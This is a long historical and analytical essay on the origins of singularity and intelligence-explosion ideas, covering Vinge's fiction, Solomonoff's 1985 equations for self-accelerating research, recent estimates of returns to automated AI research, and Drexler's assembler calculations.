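Roodman's series also contains less independent evidence than its length suggests. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC, so Roodman multiplied 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 each to get his starting figure. Until about 1800, nearly all the growth in output is growth in population, so for most of its length his curve is essentially von Foerster's population curve converted to dollars. This makes the population explanation of the slowdown more convincing, because it applies to both curves. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a commentary by a colleague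 of his, argues that in the most plausible growth models ideas get harder to find, so an economy needs an exponentially growing population just to keep growing exponentially. In such models, faster growth returns only if extra output once again produces extra researchers.

Roodman does not expect infinite output, because inventions take time to spread. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, and thinks AI is the most likely route to explosive growth, if it comes.

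William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics at Yale, looked for signs of a singularity in economic data rather than extending a curve. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) asks what the data should already show if information technology were carrying the economy towards a singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20 per cent a year. In his model, computers and software can replace labour fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. The simulation that Robin Hanson quotes in *Failed Singularity Model* uses 1.25. Although technology improves the productivity of capital by a steady 10 per cent a year, growth accelerates because the part of the economy that improves fastest makes up a growing share of the whole.

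If the model is right, productivity growth should be rising, but in Nordhaus's American figures, which run to 2014, it peaked in the 1950s. Capital should also be growing much faster than output, and it was not. Capital's share of national income should be climbing towards 100 per cent. It was climbing, but so slowly that it would not pass 80 per cent, the level at which acceleration becomes obvious in the simulation, until about 2100. Four of the six tests in the working paper were negative or ambiguous. The two positive ones, based on capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock, put the singularity about a century away.

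These tests improve on reading dates off a graph because each could have given the opposite result. They are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way by 2014. They are much weaker evidence about what comes later, because they test for only one gradual process, in which computers take over a growing share of production while the pace of innovation stays fixed. If machines began to do the innovating, that pace would change, and a slow trend in capital's share of income between 1948 and 2014 would give little warning.

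## Vinge and other science fiction writers, 1966 to 1989

Nordhaus's tests did not cover machines that take over invention, and neither did most of the older curves. Science fiction writers came to that possibility through a practical problem, which is that a writer of ordinary intelligence is badly placed to decide what a character more intelligent than any human would do. Vinge ran into this problem as a teenager, and over the next twenty-five years he turned it into a claim about history.

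### A chimpanzee and a computer

In 1962, in his last year of high school, Vinge wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. His younger sister thought the plot sounded dull, except for the part where scientists try the link on a chimpanzee. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story as "Bookworm, Run!" and saved the human hero for a later story, which he considered the important one. The magazine *Analog* published "Bookworm, Run!" in March 1966. Vinge describes this in a commentary that Barnes & Noble's page for *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* reproduces with the story.

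The chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, lives in a secret laboratory under northern Michigan in an imagined 1984. A signal that passes through rock links his brain to a powerful computer hidden elsewhere in the tunnels. The scientists had connected the computer to the US government's central files to program it, and nobody cut the connection afterwards. Norman has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old and prefers science fiction to schoolwork. He copies everything in the files, about 10^15 bits, which would now fit on a handful of hard disks. When he learns that knowing much of it is punishable by death, he runs for Canada. In less than six hours he escapes from the most secure site in the country, evades a large military force and deduces the existence of a Soviet spy ring that American intelligence had missed. He fails because he strays so far from his computer that the signals arrive late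 and his mind breaks down.

The story also includes a cheap fusion pack that lets anyone generate power from the water vapour in the air. Vinge worked out its effects in some detail. Power companies fail, mines close, a depression follows and the Soviet Union collapses. Nobody has invented such a pack, but a reader can follow every step. The amplifier's effects are harder to follow. At the end General Pederson, who commands the site, says that the fusion pack would eventually break up the cities, but that the amplifier meant "an increased capability for invention", so every later invention would come from a mind that was better at inventing.

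Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine, published a year earlier, expresses nearly the same thought, but Vinge's superior inventor is an improved person rather than a separate machine. Vinge later called this route intelligence amplification (IA), meaning the use of computers, networks and interfaces to raise human intelligence. The idea was rare in 1962 but not new. In his September 2005 talk, Vinge listed Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" beside his own story as an example.

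Pederson wants to suppress the amplifier. He argues that if the army gives it to the wrong person, nobody will be able to stop him, because "we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we". Then he learns that the Soviets have already wired a dog to a computer and that one of their leaders intends to be next. He decides that going first would probably be a disaster, but going second certainly would be. The story ends with the thought that the world would soon be "unimaginably different".

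This story contains only part of Vinge's later idea. The Alexandrian, a site that publishes criticism, finds the whole idea in it, on the ground that Vinge's superhuman intellect is incomprehensible. But Norman is easy to understand. He knows an enormous amount, but he wants what a frightened child wants, and he gets his plans from adventure novels. Only the last line concerns a world that nobody can imagine, and even Pederson makes a forecast about that world. He thinks that choosing the wrong person would mean the "death or domestication" of the human race. He is forecasting a result without knowing the steps, as a weak chess player can safely predict that a champion will win without being able to guess the champion's moves.

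### Campbell's letter

Vinge says that he never wrote the sequel to "Bookworm, Run!" about the first amplified human. He once tried "something similar", a story about a superhuman person, and John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, sent it back with the verdict "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge gives neither a title nor a date for the rejected story. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), a review of one of his novels, tells a well-known version in which Vinge did return to his human hero and Campbell turned that story down.

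Vinge concluded from the letter that a writer should keep superhuman characters offstage, show them as children, or put them in disguise, as Campbell had done in his own fiction. He adds that a television comedy found another solution by making the superman senile. Other writers were already using such methods. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* lists stories from 1954 onwards that show a leap in intelligence through its effect on animals, or on people who had started well below average. In his first novel, *Grimm's World* (1969), Vinge put a woman of unprecedented intelligence on a primitive planet.

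Campbell's rule is too strong. By choosing the solution first and working backwards, detective writers can create characters who reason faster than they do themselves. An author can also spend a week on something that a character thinks of in a second. Both methods work as long as the author could eventually reach the same idea. Vinge's argument depends on the harder case, in which more time would not help. For example, he writes that a bright man like Mark Twain could predict television, but a dog never could.

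By the time Vinge published his commentary in the collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), he had generalized the writer's problem. Leggiere (1998), in *True Names...And Other Dangers*, reproduces a few lines of it. Vinge had tried "a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He says the same thing happens whenever people consider creating intelligences greater than their own. In the text that Barnes & Noble reproduces, from 2001, he adds that history will then have reached a singularity, where extrapolation breaks down and "new models must be applied". He says writers can at best creep up on it and "hang ten" at the edge, a surfing term for standing with the toes over the front of the board.

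This is hindsight, since he was explaining a story from 1962 with a term he adopted in the 1980s. In 2001 he also said that his outlook in the 1960s came from ideas that others had "put into the air", and he named Good, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and the cybernetician Ross Ashby. Licklider published a paper on "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960, and a scientist in "Bookworm, Run!" defends his work as "human-computer symbiosis".

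Campbell's letter was about characters, but the 1987 commentary is about the world. A mind that nobody can understand makes the future unpredictable only if it strongly influences events. A superhuman intelligence that worked only on number theory, in isolation, would leave most forecasts as accurate as before. The arms race in "Bookworm, Run!" gives a reason to expect such influence, because both governments expect to use the amplified mind to win.

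### "True Names" and a panel in Pittsburgh

Vinge wrote the novella "True Names" in 1979 and published it in 1981. It grew out of a typed conversation between Vinge and a stranger on a shared computer, both using false names. Vinge ended the exchange by claiming to be a personality simulator that would give itself away if it went on talking.

In the novella, as SciFi Mind describes it, Roger Pollack lives quietly in northern California but is known as Mr. Slippery in the Other Plane, a shared virtual world where people appear in whatever form they like. Anyone who learns a member's real name gains power over that member. A member called the Mailman is trying to take over the real world, and turns out to be a government program that kept growing after its makers abandoned it. To fight it, Pollack takes control of so much of the world's computing power that his mind grows far beyond its original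 size.

Here Vinge did portray a superhuman mind. He did so by describing how small Pollack's old self now seemed, "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become". The image conveys the larger mind's size but not its thoughts. Pollack then gives up the extra power, which let Vinge finish the story with a character of ordinary intelligence.

Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he first used the word "singularity" for this idea in public in 1982. He was on a panel in Pittsburgh at the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which Carnegie-Mellon University hosted. An earlier interview, for the magazine *Locus* in January 2001, supports the date and gives his reasoning, in a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*. It had occurred to him on the panel that if anybody built a machine equal to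 a human, things would very soon be very different. The result would be in some sense unknowable, because "the creative impetus would not be from us".

Vinge gave both accounts himself, about twenty years after the event. The dictionary's earliest printed example of the word in this sense comes from his *Omni* column of January 1983, so the 1982 date depends on his memory. The date is still easy to believe, because the column appeared only a few months later and makes much the same argument.

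### The *Omni* column

The column was about 900 words long and appeared on the magazine's opinion page, "First Word". In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Socrates, 2012) shows a scan of the page and treats the column as the first use of the term in its modern sense, which is correct if only printed uses are counted.

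In the central passage, Vinge predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then have reached "a kind of singularity". He calls this transition "impenetrable" and likens it to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". After it, he writes, the world will pass "far beyond our understanding". The passage doesn't mention a curve or a rate of progress. Creating greater intelligence would bring about the transition whether progress over the preceding century had been fast or slow.

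At the centre of a black hole, the equations of general relativity give infinite density and are no longer useful. In an essay that the Long Now Foundation published in 1999, Stewart Brand quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that at such a point "our ability to predict the future would break down". Vinge borrowed this failure of prediction but not the infinite density.

The comparison is flawed because the view into a black hole is blocked by its event horizon, the boundary from inside which no light can escape, and not by the singularity itself. The horizon might have suited Vinge better, because it hides the interior only from people outside. A traveller who falls through can see what is there, just as a superhuman mind would presumably understand its own world. The unpredictability Vinge describes depends on who is trying to foresee the world as well as on the world itself.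 The physics only illustrates this unpredictability, and his reasons for expecting it are the ones he gave in the example of the dog.

Vinge believes that the singularity "already haunts" a number of science fiction writers, because it makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. An interstellar civilisation would take centuries to build. If superhuman intelligence arrives long before then, every story about starships and galactic empires is set after the transition, where a human author has nothing to extrapolate from. Anyone who wants to set a story more than a century ahead therefore needs "a nuclear war in between" to keep the world intelligible. The passage gives no explicit date for the transition, but this implies that Vinge expected it before 2083.

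He felt this as a personal loss. He told Blaschke that he liked both scientifically careful stories and the sweep of Olaf Stapledon, who wrote histories of the future covering billions of years. The two now conflicted, because the likely builders of interstellar empires were post-human and he and his readers were not. People also seemed able to foresee less far ahead than before. He told Salon (1999) that in the early 1960s it had been easy to have ideas that then took 20 or 30 years to come true.

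Writers' discomfort is weak evidence about the future. Novels need characters that readers can care about, and authors leave out many likely futures for that reason alone. Vinge told Blaschke that people who think about technical progress mostly arrive at the idea independently. That makes it a natural idea, but it could still be wrong, and the people he had in mind read many of the same magazines, so they may not have reached it independently. The column's point about the order of future inventions is stronger. A forecaster who predicts starships for 2300 is assuming that nobody will have built a superior mind by then, and should explain why.

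### The empty planet in *Marooned in Realtime*

Three years later Vinge built a detective novel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), around the transition. Its characters have travelled into the far future in "bobbles", fields inside which no time passes. They left at different dates and for different reasons, and all of them came out after 2250 to find the cities in ruins and everyone else gone. When the novel opens, about fifty million years have passed, the continents have moved and new species have evolved. Somebody has murdered one of the leaders of the attempt to rebuild civilisation. The detective has to find the killer, and the survivors also argue about what happened to the rest of humanity.

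Their theories include ecological collapse, nuclear war and aliens. Vinge seems to favour an explanation that *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* attributes to the astronauts Della Lu and Tunç Blumenthal. It comes in a speech that Stephens quotes at length, which goes roughly as follows.

1. For two thousand years almost every measure of progress grew exponentially. From the nineteenth century onwards people extrapolated the trends and got results that looked absurd, such as vehicles faster than sound and men on the moon. The results came true, and progress continued.
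2. By 2200 people could raise human intelligence itself, which is "the basis of all progress".
3. By the middle of that century, the speaker guesses, they could achieve any goal that anyone can state "objectively, without internal contradictions".
4. Fifty years later there would still be goals and striving, but of a kind that the survivors could not understand.

The speaker therefore rejects the name "the Extinction" and calls what happened a singularity, a place where extrapolation fails and people need new models, which are "beyond our intelligence".

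The speech combines an argument from exponential trends with an argument from intelligence. The wall appears when intelligence rises, not anywhere on the trend. The trend only brings humanity to the point where it can raise its own intelligence. Any other route to that point would lead to the same ending, so a lucky discovery after two centuries of stagnation would only delay it.

The last clause also makes a stronger claim than the 1987 commentary. Physicists who find a singularity in their equations hope for a better theory, and "new models must be applied" allows the same hope about history. But if the new models are beyond human intelligence, no amount of research by people as they are now will help.

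The speech also changes the obstacle. "Bookworm, Run!" was about what a superior mind could do, whereas the survivors are puzzled by what such minds would want. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* gives a good example from the novel. In the early twenty-third century, a group of people slightly more intelligent than present-day humans learns how to distil antimatter from the sun and build a time machine. Two years later, another group, slightly more intelligent still, finds these projects boring. A forecaster who correctly predicted both machines could still have been wrong about how people would spend their time.

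Step three is exaggerated even within the story. "Travel faster than light" is a clear goal with no internal contradiction, but it may be physically impossible at any level of intelligence. The argument needs only the weaker claim that people meet enough of their present goals to move on to others.

Brand reports that the characters also reconstruct the pace of innovation before the end. Innovations that had once taken years were arriving within months and then within days, and after that the record stopped. Either hyperbolic or exponential growth could produce this pattern. If the number of innovations a year doubles every ten years, which is exponential growth, the gap between them shrinks from a year to a day in about 85 years.

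Vinge never confirms the theory, and he deliberately gives little evidence for it. A plague or a war would also leave an empty planet. The witnesses who left latest had seen the most advanced technology, so they extrapolate from the point closest to the event, but none of them saw it. Because the bobbles carried his characters past the event, Vinge could write about a singularity without describing one, which extends Campbell's rule about keeping supermen offstage to a whole civilisation.

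The previous book, *The Peace War* (1984), takes place after a war and a general collapse, which Vinge used to delay the singularity until the twenty-third century. He had recommended this device in *Omni*. The dates in the later novel are therefore not a forecast. According to the Long Now Foundation's essay, he predicted in a 1985 afterword that the singularity would really happen, and within his readers' lifetimes.

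### Bear's cells and Stiegler's slow seduction

Greg Bear's "Blood Music" appeared in *Analog* in June 1983, five months after the *Omni* column. A biologist has engineered his own white blood cells to think. When his employer orders him to destroy them, he injects them into himself to smuggle them out of the laboratory. The cells grow intelligent, discover that they are living inside a person and begin to rebuild him. A doctor friend kills him, but too late to stop the cells from spreading. Vinge later cited the story as an example of the major changes happening within hours. In the longer version, a novel published in 1985, a few people are immune, which lets Bear tell the story through them.

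In practice, people in Bear's story cannot foresee the change because they get no warning, though the cells do also become minds that people cannot follow. One man made the decisive advance in secret, so it would not have appeared in any trend, and by the time anyone else understood it, it was too late to revise their expectations. The growth itself could have been ordinary exponential growth. If the number of people the cells had changed doubled every hour, starting with one person, they would reach all 4.7 billion people then alive in about 32 hours. No government could respond to growth that fast, and it would have felt like a wall to everyone on Earth.

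Marc Stiegler, a software developer, went to the other extreme in "The Gentle Seduction", which *Analog* published in April 1989. It opens near Mount Rainier with a man who works with computers and a woman who works with trees. He asks her whether she has heard of Singularity, and explains that it will come when technology changes so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". He thinks it will take at least a hundred years, according to a line quoted by a reader in a Hacker News thread on the story. She has no wish to put machines in her head, but over a very long life she accepts one small improvement after another, each sensible at the time, until she is far beyond anything human. The publisher's blurb for Stiegler's 1990 collection describes technology as the "gentle seducer".

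The man credits this definition to Vinge (the magazine printed the name as "Vernor and Vinge"), but it differs from the idea in Vinge's *Omni* column, where the obstacle is a mind superior to ours. In Stiegler's version, the obstacle is the rate of change compared with how fast people can learn, which does not require a superior mind. The word had also appeared in the magazine's non-fiction by then. Three months before the story, *Analog* ran a factual article by Stiegler, which Author Wars' *Hypermedia and the Singularity* lists as a nominee for the magazine's award.

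Stiegler's definition gives a date to exponential growth, which has no special point of its own, by marking when it crosses a fixed human limit. Suppose the amount a person has to learn each year to keep up doubles every ten years, and people can manage at most thirty times today's load. They would fall behind for good after about 49 years. If people can raise the limit, the date comes later, and if their capacity to learn also doubles every ten years, it never comes. This is more or less what happens to the woman in the story, who keeps up with the change because she changes too.

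Slower progress would therefore solve the problem as Stiegler defines it, but it would help much less with Vinge's, because a dog could not have predicted television even with a thousand years' notice. Stiegler also made his problem easier by following one rather isolated woman, who could take each improvement when she felt ready for it. General Pederson did not have that choice because he had to worry about a talking dog under the Urals.

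## Solomonoff's 1985 equations for self-accelerating research

Ray Solomonoff published two equations for self-accelerating research in June 1985, in a five-page article for the journal *Human Systems Management*. He had trained as a physicist, and in 1956 he attended the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. In 1960 he invented algorithmic probability, a theory of prediction that gives most weight to explanations a short computer program can express. By 1985 he was running a one-man company, Oxbridge Research, in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

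In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) estimates how long machines would take to match a whole scientific community and then far surpass it. His equations reach infinity at a date he called the "infinity point". In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, his widow, Grace Solomonoff (2026), describes this point as an early version of the singularity. The article mentions neither Good nor Vinge.

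### Seven milestones

Solomonoff divided the history of AI into seven milestones, of which only the first had already happened.

| Milestone | What it is | Solomonoff's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth workshop | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, covering what looks creative or insightful in people | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more probably 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps only 5 to 10 years after B |
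| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and absorb most of it | The same as C |
| E | A machine that solves problems about as well as a person, in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years, in his worked example |

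He called B "the most critical bottleneck". Too few people were working on general theory, and he thought the shortage was getting worse because expert systems had begun to make money and were drawing bright graduate students into industry. These programs apply a large store of specialist knowledge to one field. Solomonoff also doubted that anyone could get to E by loading many expert systems into one very fast computer, as a Japanese project was then trying to do. Expert systems imitate the conscious part of human thinking, and he suspected that the unconscious part does much of the interesting work in a different way.

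He had a personal stake in this. According to Grace Solomonoff, he had been looking for a general technique for solving all problems since he was about sixteen, and the article lists his own research among the promising approaches to B. The milestones also have not come in the order he expected. By the early 2020s large language models could read almost any English text, which is roughly Milestone D, but their makers had no general theory of problem solving. Solomonoff was right, though, that programming in all the nuances of English by hand would be too arduous, and that a machine would have to learn them from context.

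### Two equations

To get from E to G, Solomonoff needed to know how fast a partly artificial research community would grow. Let c be the size of that community, including both people and machines, with c = 1 for the human community alone. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. Let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers, scaled so that at R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community.

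The first equation is about buying machines:

dc/dt = Rx

The second is about what the community achieves:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The left-hand side is the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar, so doubling the number of researchers doubles that rate. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, which gives A = (ln 2)/4 = 0.1733. Once the machines match the people, c is 2 and the cost halves every two years.

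The two equations combine in a few steps. The second is the same as dx/dt = Acx. The first gives x·dt = dc/R, and substituting this into the second gives dx = (A/R)c·dc. Adding up from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives

x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R)

and putting that back into the first equation gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the c² term dominates and the growth is hyperbolic. The time for c to reach infinity is the integral of 1/(A(c² − 1)/2 + R) from c = 1 to infinity, which is finite for any positive R. Solomonoff's printed times are slightly too long.

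| R | Printed time (years) | Exact integral (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

The errors are all between five and seven weeks and in the same direction, and they don't affect Solomonoff's argument. He may have solved the equation numerically, in steps, which could explain them, because the simplest way of doing so always lags behind a curve that bends upwards.

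The wait depends only weakly on the budget. Spending a hundredth as much lengthens it from 4.5 years to 21.4. A tenfold cut can never add more than about 13.3 years, because in that time the human community would make computing ten times cheaper on its own.

Later writers tend to remember a simpler model. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) gives the name "Solomonoff's law" to Yudkowsky's 1996 version of the speed explosion, in which artificial researchers speed up at no extra cost whenever computers do. In Solomonoff's equations, a machine never gets faster after purchase. Cheaper computing only lets the same money buy more machines, and if nobody spends anything, c stays at 1.

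### The infinity point in 2036

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's creative computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold by 2025, to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make R = 0.1 and put the infinity point about eleven years later, in 2036.

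Progress looks modest for most of that time. The machines match the human community after 5.3 years. The combined community reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9 years, six weeks before the infinity point.

The example also assumes that somebody has written the software by 2025. A delay in the software would postpone the infinity point by a shorter time, because hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. If the software arrived in 2033, the ten thousand machines would cost $25 million, R would be 0.4 for the same budget, and the remaining wait would be 6.6 years. The eight-year delay would therefore postpone the infinity point by less than four years.

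Solomonoff did not expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he thought the assumption most likely to fail was that the cost of computing would keep falling. Each past improvement had needed a radically new technology. He foresaw enough new technologies for "several more orders of magnitude", but beyond that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He therefore claimed only that growth by a factor of at least 100 within the eleven years was very likely, and he counted that as Milestone G.

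Even this requires a lot of new technology. By the formula for x, a community a hundred times as large requires computing power per dollar to rise about 8,700-fold in those eleven years. The old rate of doubling every four years would give less than a sevenfold rise. Combined with the thousandfold gain needed before 2025, the required increase is nearly seven orders of magnitude.

He then considered how a scientific community a hundred times as large would affect everyone else. He imagined the previous century's discoveries and inventions, from relativity and aeroplanes to lasers and large computers, all arriving in one year. People had handled nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it. He hoped the machines could explain each new technology, and thought people would be foolish to use any they could not understand. Unlike Vinge, he expected forecasting to improve, since the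 machines would have better models and more computing power. Publishing a forecast could still change what people do and make the forecast wrong.

When it was too late to change the paper, Solomonoff thought that his price for a brain-sized computer might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. With a factor of 10, R falls to 0.01 and the infinity point moves to 2046. But he might also have overestimated, by at least as much, the size of machine needed to match the community. Scientists communicate with one another through slow verbal channels, while every part of a large machine can have rapid access to every other part, so he expected a machine n times larger to be much more than n times as productive. For the same reason, he thought two experts would achieve more if they shared one brain than if they worked in the same room.

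### The price of a brain

The four-year halving time was much too long. Hutter gives 1.5 years as the doubling time for computing power, and that figure reduces the eleven-year wait to 5.6 years.

Solomonoff's starting price was wrong in the other direction. Hutter cites estimates that put the brain's capacity at 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. A Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of 1985, managed about two billion and cost around $15 million. Even at the lower estimate, matching one brain would have cost more than $7 trillion, rather than Solomonoff's $10 million. The two errors almost cancel. Solomonoff's figures imply a price of $10,000 per brain in 2025. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, costs roughly $30,000 and performs about 10^15 operations a second, though at lower precision than the Cray.

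The hardware arrived roughly on his schedule, along with far more money than he had assumed. At $10 billion a year, R would be 100 and the infinity point would be about six months away. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading AI company could already run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if it had expert-level AI systems that cost no more to run than today's. Computing power for ten thousand artificial scientists is therefore no longer the constraint. In 2025, no software was good enough to do the whole job, which supports Solomonoff's view that the bottleneck was intellectual, but not his view that it had to be a general theory.

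### Do more researchers mean faster progress?

The second equation is a more serious weakness. Solomonoff set A by supposing that a community of constant size halves the cost of computing every four years. But the number of people working on computers had been growing for decades, and if progress sped up in proportion to their number, the halving time should have been shrinking. Chan and colleagues list computer hardware among the fields where keeping up the same pace has taken many more researchers, because the easy improvements come first.

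Economists allow for this with two extra numbers. In Solomonoff's notation, the second equation becomes

d(ln x)/dt = A·c^λ/x^β

The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) are the two measures whose difference gave e in the model that Li and colleagues study. λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is above 0 when ideas get harder to find. Solomonoff's equations have λ = 1 and β = 0, so they include neither effect. The revised equations reach infinity at a finite date only if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r, so r must exceed 1.

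Keeping λ at 1 and R at 0.1, as in the 2025 example, and changing only β gives these times:

| β | Returns r | Hundredfold community (years) | Infinity point (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 32 | 147 |
| 1 | 1 | 36 | never |

Solomonoff was wise to claim only the factor of 100, which still holds when changes in β delay the infinity point by more than a century or remove it. However, the growth in the last two rows isn't evidence of a useful feedback loop. Even if the machines contributed nothing to research, the same budget would produce a hundredfold increase in the community in about 30 years if the cost of computing kept halving every four years.

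### Measured returns

Current models mostly apply the revised equation to software instead of hardware. When a better algorithm halves the computing needed to run an artificial researcher, the same computers can run twice as many, without anyone building or buying more hardware. Ord points out that Solomonoff had already used the central idea in 1985, that more efficient computing can supply more research labour.

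Researchers now estimate r from data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with improvements in software. Their central estimates of r, as Chan and colleagues report them, run from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The uncertainty is large. In two of the three fields the 90 per cent range includes values below 1, and for language models it runs from 1.07 to 3.21.

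Chan and colleagues work out what such returns would mean if AI systems did all of the research. They average the estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the values Li and colleagues use to date a divergence. At these values, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. Like Solomonoff, Chan and colleagues don't take the infinity literally. The growth theory Ord describes rules out a λ above 1, but Solomonoff's second afterthought would predict one.

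These calculations, like Solomonoff's equations, leave out the computers that researchers need for experiments. Solomonoff assumes that the whole budget is spent on researchers. Ho and Whitfill estimate, from how AI companies divide their research budgets, that computing accounts for about two thirds of research input. If the stock of computers stays fixed while the number of artificial researchers grows, the effective returns fall to a third of the measured ones. A range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low to sustain the explosion.

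That result assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for missing computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the extent of this substitution using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, researchers and computing are substitutes, so a company short of one can use more of the other. When they allowed for the growing size of the leading AI models, the two became complements, meaning that adding researchers without computers soon achieves almost nothing. With so little data, the answer depends on the choice of model.

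The minimum delays that Ord describes would also stop growth from following Solomonoff's equations to the infinity point. When Solomonoff's community is a hundred times its original size, the cost of computing halves every fifteen days, which is far too little time to design and manufacture new chips.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions the usual assumption that a single number can represent a research community. The assumption implies that enough weak researchers are as good as any strong one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

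Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Neither can replace the other, because without gains in capability the tasks left to people slow research as a whole, and without gains in efficiency a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both.

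In Tadepalli's central estimate, capability has returns of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. Efficiency has returns of 1.07, just above it. This is efficiency's continuous growth rate of 0.92 a year divided by the research staff's rate of 0.86. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs come from noisy historical data. The model also leaves out experiments, and including them would probably lower the figure.

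Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. In a note on a related set of models, METR (2026) is least sure how much a more capable AI system would speed up the search for better algorithms, and it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Solomonoff's second equation describes the same relationship for hardware instead of software, and he had to guess it too.

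## Drexler and Moravec on machines that design and think, 1986 to 1988

Solomonoff's equations described a growing number of researchers but left out how anyone would build and test their designs. K. Eric Drexler made that the main subject of *Engines of Creation*, a popular book published in 1986. In 1988 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated the price of a machine equivalent to a human brain, which Solomonoff had only guessed. The two men knew of each other's work, and Moravec had reviewed *Engines* in *Technology Review* (*Book Review*, 1986). Vinge later drew on both men's books.

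### A year of engineering every ten seconds

Drexler's central idea was the assembler, an imagined machine smaller than a living cell that would build objects by putting molecules in place one at a time. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes a passage from the book in which an advanced assembler has a million atoms and up to ten thousand moving parts. Adding a computer to control it and a tape of instructions might bring the total to a billion atoms.

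Drexler expected assemblers to be fast because they would be small. An arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can swing back and forth about fifty million times as often, so placing a million atoms a second would be slow for it. At that rate, a device made of a billion atoms could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours and 36 doublings, one device would have become 68 billion. Drexler pointed out that this exponential growth would soon use up the raw materials.

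Drexler expected assemblers to shorten the time it takes to build things, and what he called technical AI to shorten the time it takes to design them. Technical AI meant programs that deal with the physical world. They could transform engineering without understanding people or being able to hold a conversation. His main example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had designed winning fleets for a war game and a new kind of electronic component.

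Drexler estimated how fast an artificial mind could run by comparing the brain's components with electronic ones. Electronic switches are many millions of times faster than synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, which take thousandths of a second to respond. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, which move at less than 100 metres a second. The smaller of these two advantages limits the overall speed, so a brain built from electronic parts should run about a million times faster than a living one. Drexler thought that assemblers could also fit such a brain into a cubic centimetre, which would make the signal paths about ten times shorter and raise the speed advantage to ten million times.

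Heat was the most likely obstacle, so Drexler worked out a design at the lower speed. A brain uses about 15 watts, so a machine a million times as fast would use about 15 megawatts at the same efficiency. He imagined a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of cooling channels, with three tons of water passing through it every minute. That much water would carry off 15 megawatts by warming about 70 degrees Celsius, so his numbers are consistent. The machine would do as much design work in ten seconds as an engineer does in a year.

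If design takes half of a project's time, and building and testing take the other half, making design a million times faster cuts the total by only about half. Drexler's argument therefore depends on assemblers as well as AI, and the fast AI itself depends on assemblers to build its hardware. Together, AI and assemblers would greatly shorten the delays that, on Ord's analysis, keep growth from going vertical. Some delay would remain, because an assembler would still take about 17 minutes to copy itself.

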